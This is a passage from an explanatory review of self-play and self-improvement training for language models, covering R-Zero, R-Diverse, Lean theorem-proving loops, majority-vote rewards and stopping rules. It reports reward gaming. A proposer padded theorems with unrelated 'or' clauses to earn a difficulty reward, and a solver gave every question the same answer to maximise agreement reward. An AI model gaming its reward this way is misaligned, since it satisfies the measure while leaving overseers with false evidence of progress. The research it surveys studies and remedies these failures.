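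More computing closes the gap slowly. For text, $\alpha$ is 0.123, so ten times as much computing removes about a quarter of the remaining distance to $E$, and halving that distance takes about 280 times as much. The exponent is slightly better than those reported for training on text, but $E$ is also higher, because practice on invented programs cannot teach the learner English vocabulary or facts about the world. Cowsik and colleagues call such knowledge "contingent information" and do not propose abandoning natural data.

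Self-play could serve as a first stage of training, before real data. A model that began with self-play needed 320 million tokens of real audio to finish learning, while a randomly initialised one needed 496 million. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. These figures exclude the computing used for self-play, and the two models' errors had become much closer by the end.

### Do fixed tasks stall?

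A fixed set of problems, like any fixed environment, limits what a model can learn, because a model that solves them all gets no further training signal. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* that good human data is running out and that this has slowed progress from human supervision.

The strongest models improved fast in 2025 and 2026, usually through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, mostly problems in mathematics and programming. The learner needs no opponent. According to Zhao and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 was among the first models to use this approach at scale, and DeepSeek's R1 was the first open-weight model to match o1.

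This doesn't refute the argument about fixed environments, because the tasks changed. People can add harder problems when a model masters the old ones, doing by hand what a proposer is meant to do automatically. A checker can also remain useful after a model has solved any particular list of problems. A program that verifies proofs will accept a proof of any theorem, including ones nobody has proved yet, so its limit may be as distant as perfect play in Go. Self-play therefore has to compete with a large and growing supply of human-made tasks.

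Small models do about as well when trained on self-generated problems as on human-labelled ones. Huang and colleagues trained the Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on human-labelled problems, on R-Zero's own problems, and on a mixture. It averaged 50.6, 49.9 and 51.0 respectively on the seven mathematics tests, and 32.1, 31.2 and 33.1 on general reasoning. Running R-Zero first and then training on labelled problems worked better still, beating labelled problems alone by 2.35 points. Kuba and colleagues also got their best result by adding self-play to ordinary training, so self-play looks more useful as a supplement than as a replacement. None of these runs was long enough to show whether the human problems would have stopped helping, which is the problem self-play is supposed to solve.

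The leading laboratories have said little about whether they use self-play to train their strongest models. Kuba and colleagues at Meta and Huang and colleagues at Tencent have published on self-play, but they tested openly available models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Laboratories could be using proposers to generate some of their checkable tasks without announcing it, so the public record isn't enough to determine how much self-play has contributed.

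### Silver's case, and a reply

David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo Zero, thinks learning from human data will not be enough. In the 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", he and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue that a system trained on human data learns what people already know, while new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries are not in that data. An agent that acts and observes the results produces its own data, which improves as the agent does. AlphaZero is the obvious precedent. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience.

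"Experience" is broader than self-play. It includes experiments, measurements and the effects of an agent's actions on the world, so it could supply the contingent information that Cowsik and colleagues' learner lacked. It also includes reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so the recent progress of language models partly supports Silver's view, even though little of that progress came from self-play.

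The most serious objection is that the judge may be unreliable. AlphaZero could learn from its own games because the rules of chess and Go determine every result immediately and without error. Yu and colleagues surveyed research on self-play with language models and found it concentrated in areas where answers can be checked. In other areas, the judge is usually another model. They tested nine such models on 150 examples in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. The judges picked the better answer between 36% and 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Giving them written criteria raised this to between 64% and 84%. A solver that trains against such a judge for long enough is likely to find the remaining errors, as Kuba and colleagues' solver did with Python.

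Silver and Sutton propose taking rewards from the real world. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a person's heart rate and sleep. These rewards are harder to game than a reward model's scores, although somebody still has to choose what to measure. They are also slow to collect. AlphaGo Zero learned from 29 million games, and nobody can run that many clinical trials. Yu and colleagues add that feedback in scientific research is rare and late, and that the right standard for judging a result may become clear only after much experimentation.

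## Why language-model self-play levels off or collapses, and the proposed remedies

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) ran R-Zero, the loop in which a language model sets itself mathematics questions, for five iterations. The models improved for the first three and then got worse. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 42.6 on seven mathematics tests before training, 49.1 after the third iteration and 42.9 after the fifth, losing nearly all of its gain. An 8-billion-parameter model lost less, rising from 49.2 to 54.7 and then slipping to 53.1.

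### Questions that repeat in disguise

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the wording of questions within the current batch. Li and colleagues point out that this leaves the proposer two ways to repeat a question. It can reuse questions from earlier iterations, because R-Zero keeps no record of them. It can also put the same mathematics in a different story. One question might give the number of heads and legs in a yard of chickens and rabbits, and another the number of vehicles and wheels in a car park. The two questions share little wording, but the same pair of equations solves both.

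The researchers had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three closest earlier questions. It classified 71% of R-Zero's questions as repeats at the start and 84% by the end. R-Zero's own repetition penalty fell over the same period, so the questions were becoming more varied by that measure.

R-Diverse compares methods of solution instead of wording. A coding model translates each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, and a second network converts the program into a list of numbers, so that similar programs get similar lists. R-Diverse also stores the lists from all earlier iterations. If $s_{\max}$ is a new question's similarity to the closest stored one and $s_{\text{mean}}$ its average similarity to all of them, the proposer loses

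$$\tfrac12\max(0,\,s_{\max}-0.5)+\tfrac12\max(0,\,s_{\text{mean}}-0.25)$$

A question with a closest match of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 loses 0.25. The proposer can earn at most 0.5 for well-chosen difficulty, so this penalty removes at least half of that reward. The solver also trains on some old questions to limit forgetting.

With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at the fifth iteration, when it averaged 52.6. It reached 49.6 without the memory and 50.5 without the comparison of programs. Both figures are far above R-Zero's 42.9, so either change alone seems to prevent most of the decline.

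Five iterations is a short test, and both methods peaked and then declined when Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran them for 15 rounds in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. R-Diverse peaked at 49.9% accuracy in round 8 and ended at 45.5%, while R-Zero peaked at 48.7% in round 9 and ended at 44.3%. R-Zero's peak came much later than in the first experiment, so the timing depends on the set-up.

### Problems that are hard but useless

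A proposer can also write new problems that don't help the solver improve. Bailey, Wen and colleagues found this in long runs of theorem proving (*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, 2026). They used Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so the solver never received credit for a wrong answer.

The aim was to solve as many of 3,323 fixed problems as possible. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter model, the solver, attempted every problem eight times. For each problem it had never solved, a second copy of the model, the proposer, proposed a simpler, related problem, and the solver trained on that as well. The proposer's reward was zero if all eight attempts at its problem failed or if the problem was among the easiest 30% of the batch. Otherwise, the reward was the fraction of attempts that failed.

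Late in the run, the proposer began to earn this reward easily by writing theorems with long conclusions of the form "A or B or C", which joined mostly unrelated statements. Such theorems made up fewer than 10% of the original problems but eventually more than 80% of the proposer's. Their conclusions were nearly ten times as long as those of the originals. Adding clauses probably makes a theorem harder to read without making it impossible to prove, and the reward favours theorems that are hard but provable. The solver now had many more problems that it could sometimes solve, but they did little to help it with the original ones.

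The remedy is a third copy of the model, called the guide, which stays fixed during self-play. It rates each proposed problem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and notes any unnecessary assumptions. The score is the relevance plus 2, minus the complexity, plus 1 if every assumption is needed. The score can't go below 0, and it is always 0 if the complexity is 3 or 4. The table shows three problems that the solver proved in two of eight attempts.

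| Proposed problem | Relevance | Complexity | Guide's score | Reward without guide | Reward with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and directly useful | 4 | 0 | 7 | 0.75 | 5.25 |
| Useful, with an unneeded assumption and two alternatives | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| Useful, but buried among unrelated alternatives | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

With the guide, the proposer's theorems stayed about as long and as simple as the originals. To compare methods beyond the end of the runs, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of problems solved at least once,

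$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $C$ is the number of attempts generated so far, $R_0$ the starting share and $A$ the level at which the curve would flatten. When $C$ equals $C_{\text{mid}}$, the run has made half its eventual gain, and $B$ controls how sharply the curve bends. The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. The estimate varied by about 1.1% when the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data, so this difference is small. But the version with the guide was ahead throughout the run.

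On the same 3,323 problems, self-play had a 7% higher ceiling than ordinary reinforcement learning, and it passed the ordinary method's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. Self-play eventually solved almost a tenth of the 1,346 problems that the ordinary run never solved, though by then it had generated about twice as many attempts. When the proposer invented theorems without seeing an unsolved problem, self-play did no better than ordinary training. A proposer that saw the unsolved problems but was never trained helped until the solver had mastered the kinds of problem the proposer wrote.

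After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family. However, the larger model had only four attempts at each problem, while the smaller one had roughly 1,600 over the run and trained on its successes. The result shows how much self-play can improve a small model on a chosen set of problems, but it doesn't show that the small model became better at mathematics than the larger one.

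The guide also depended on human judgement. The researchers looked for flaws in the problems proposed during a long trial run and added instructions to penalise them.

### Agreement in place of truth

Lean can't check a proof written in ordinary language, so many loops, including R-Zero, reward a model for agreeing with itself. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, studied this reward without a proposer, using human-written mathematics problems. Their model answered each problem 32 times and earned a reward for every answer that matched the most common one.

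This worked surprisingly well at first. On two of three training sets, the model did about as well on new problems as a copy trained with the correct answers. On the third and hardest set, it kept pace for 400 to 600 steps, and then its accuracy collapsed while its reward jumped. The model had begun to respond to every question with nearly random text followed by the same final answer.

If a model answers 7 to every question, all 32 answers agree and each gets the full reward, so the model has solved the task perfectly as the reward defines it. Early in training, the most common answer is usually right, so rewarding agreement mostly rewards correct answers. But the reward never measures correctness, so nothing corrects the model once it finds an easier way to agree. The result is an extreme case of what Pollack and Blair called a mediocre stable state.

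Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, so a small set of problems with known answers was enough to choose when to stop.
- **Fixing the answers in advance.** The original model voted on every problem before training, and those votes never changed. Training stayed stable and the model did about as well as with votes that it kept updating.
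- **Using easier problems.** On the easiest third of the hard set, the model avoided collapse for three full passes through the data. It came close to the results of training on the whole set with correct answers.

The success of fixed answers suggests that updating the votes adds little, and that training has mostly taught the model to give on its first try answers it could already have reached by voting. The original model can reach only a limited number of answers this way.

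### Filtering problems before training

Most proposed remedies change the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that the choice of which problems enter training matters more. They used a loop like Absolute Zero's, but limited to predicting a Python program's output. Both loops filter out programs that crash or give inconsistent outputs.

The researchers switched the filter on and off and varied both rewards. The solver earned its reward either for giving the true output or for agreeing with its other 15 answers. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, which meant missing the true output in one version and missing the output the proposer had claimed in the other. The researchers repeated the experiment in a toy language of 15 arithmetic and logical operations, where every accepted program has exactly one output. The table gives the share of outputs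 the solver predicted correctly in tests.

| Proposer's standard | Solver's reward | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Toy language, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | True output | not run | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.53 |

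Every combination learned when the filter was on, even those that rewarded only agreement. When it was off, every Python run collapsed, including those with a truthful reward. In those runs, the proposer filled the training data with programs whose output depended on chance or on how Python displays a number, so the solver learned nothing from the "true" output. Such programs can't be written in the toy language, where solvers with a truthful reward stayed near their starting level.

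Pu and colleagues found that bad problems did harm when the reward was agreement. Once the solver had settled on a stock answer, ambiguous problems were the easiest to agree on, so they earned the most reward.

They also report a paradox in the unfiltered Python runs that rewarded agreement, where the run whose proposer knew the true outputs collapsed faster. They attribute this to the proposer writing cleaner programs, on which a solver can more easily learn to agree, whether or not the answer is right. In the toy language, the run with the better-informed proposer ended with the higher score, 0.38 against 0.18, so the paradox may be specific to the Python task.

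Letting even a small share of faulty programs through the filter did damage before it showed in test accuracy. When 5% got through, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely moved. Test accuracy was still 0.65 when 20% got through, but it was 0.004 at 40%. Even at 40%, an average over several kinds of test remained slightly above its starting level, so a broad score could have hidden the collapse.

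Filtering still relies on an outside check, though at an earlier stage, because the filter runs every program in Python. Sound problems may not always be enough to prevent collapse, since the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained collapsed even though its problems came from people and had definite answers. Difficulty might explain the difference, because their model was stable on the easiest third of the problems, and the Python loop also selected problems near the solver's level.

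A strict filter also did not sustain progress. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, more slowly until about step 440, and then stopped improving. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems were entering the training data. Loosening the filter to admit more of them made the results worse.

### Collapse with a correct judge

Training can collapse even with a reliable judge and a fixed set of sound problems. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming tasks with an automatic grader and no proposer. In one run, the share of tasks the model solved on the first try rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Shorter runs with several random starts and two model sizes showed the same rise and fall.

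Lin suggests that the early steps sharpen skills the model already has and further training narrows it to a few brittle habits. A more stable learning algorithm improved the final scores, but they were still about 17 points below the peak of each run. With the simpler algorithm, going back to the best version after each run and shortening the next run raised the final score from 11.8% to 22.2%.

Some of the collapse in language-model self-play may therefore come from reinforcement learning itself. Self-play can make the collapse worse, because the proposer depends on the solver's answers varying. When Bailey and colleagues used a learning algorithm that made the solver nearly deterministic, the solver either proved a theorem in all eight attempts or failed in all eight. The proposer received no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and self-play did no better than the same algorithm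 without self-play. They avoided this by training the solver only on problems it solved in at most half its attempts.

### Data with nothing left to learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, look for one condition behind these failures. They argue that a loop keeps improving only if each round's data contains more that the model can learn. To define this, they ask for the shortest description of the data $X$ that a learner with limited size and computing time could use:

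$$\min_P\Big\{|P|+\mathbb E\Big[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\Big]\Big\}$$

Here $P$ is a model of the data, $|P|$ is the length of the model's description, and the second term is the number of bits still needed to record the data with the model's help. For the best $P$, the length $|P|$ counts as learnable information, and the second term counts what looks like noise to that learner. A page of zeros has very little of either, while a page of random digits has plenty of noise but no pattern worth describing. Useful training data has a pattern that needs a long description but saves more bits than the description takes up.

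In practice, they train a model on the data and add up how much better the finished model predicts each token than the model did when that token first came up in training. A token that took 3 bits to encode at first and takes 1 bit at the end contributes 2 bits. A random digit takes about 3.3 bits both times, so it contributes nothing.

When they applied this to a loop like Absolute Zero's, learnable information fluctuated sharply between iterations instead of rising. The solver got worse and the proposer's problems became repetitive. Tasks that required writing a program to fit some examples contained far more learnable information than those that required giving an input or an output. The amount that solvers found increased with their size up to a point and then fell, apparently because larger solvers began to memorise.

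Liu and colleagues recommend three changes. Improvements in the solver should feed back into the proposer and the judge, the model's size or thinking time should grow as the data gets richer, and the system should search for outside material suited to what it can't yet do. They did not build a system with all three. They acknowledge that their measure is new, and that data can contain learnable patterns that are useless for the task.

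The measure in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* is easier to use during training. After each round, Wang and colleagues train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then test how well it predicts the next round's. If $\bar\ell(D)$ is its average error per token on data $D$, the gain in round $t$ is

$$C_t=\bar\ell(D_t)-\bar\ell(D_{t-1})$$

Suppose the error is 1.2 on the old round and 1.5 on the new one. The gain is 0.3, so the new round contains something the old one did not. If this is the first gain measured, the rule is to stop training once the gain stays below 0.03, a tenth of the first gain, for two rounds in a row.

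In 15-round runs of six methods, the gain fell below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping by this rule gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% when every run continued to the end. Stopping based on accuracy on problems with known answers worked slightly better, at 47.0%, but a loop without human data has no known answers to check against.

The same runs show that a model loses ways of solving problems if training continues past its peak accuracy. In the most basic loop, the researchers gave the model eight attempts at each of 500 problems. It solved 75.4% of the problems at least once when its accuracy peaked, but only 55.6% by round 15. The average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

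Despite its name, this "learnable information gain" measures novelty. A round of random text would also be hard to predict from the previous round, so it would score well. The measure can help detect when a loop is repeating itself, but not whether new material is worth learning.

The full method, which also gives more weight to unfamiliar examples, averaged 53.6 on the seven mathematics tests, compared with 52.6 for R-Diverse. Adding problems from public mathematics collections after the loop had stopped raised the average to 55.7. The researchers used only the questions and had the model work out its own answers, so outside questions alone produced a gain that the loop no longer could.

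### Faults in the loop or a limit?

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that a closed loop has a limit. Let $X$ be the skill the model is trying to acquire and $P_t$ its weights after round $t$. If the model writes its own questions, answers and judgements, then

$$I(P_{t+1};X)\le I(P_t;X)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that the weights contain about $X$. Reworking what a model already contains can't add information about anything else. The proof no longer applies once an outside signal enters, such as the result of running a program.

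The inequality is correct, but it rules out less than it seems to because it doesn't account for the work needed to use information. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so in this sense anyone who knows the rules has all the information about perfect play. AlphaZero started with the rules and still had a great deal to learn. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about operations that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. A proposer can instantly multiply two large primes to create a problem that is hard for the solver, who must recover the primes from their product, but whose answer the proposer already knows.

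A model that judges itself therefore has room to improve, but it can't reliably tell improvement from error. In Go, the result of the game corrects a program's poor judgement, but when a language model trains on its own majority vote, a wrong majority reinforces the error. Better filters and stopping rules can delay the damage, but they don't correct the model's judgement. The evidence suggests that how much the model can already recognise as right limits how far this kind of training can improve it.

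*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, finds the same pattern. The strongest self-improvement came from systems with formal proof checkers or similar tests, and the weakest from models that assess themselves.

Loops with a reliable checker have no such limit in principle, and their failures look more like engineering faults. But Python and Lean don't ensure that practice is relevant, as a game's rules do. Every game of chess is practice at chess, so any opponent of the right strength gives a program relevant experience. A checker can confirm that a theorem is valid and its proof correct, as it did for the tangled theorems in Bailey and colleagues' experiment, but it can't confirm that proving the theorem will help with anything else.

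Their guide supplied that missing judgement but was never trained further, and they expect harder problems to need a guide that is. They suggest training it on which proposed problems soon led the solver to prove the original theorem, since Lean can check whether the solver proved it.
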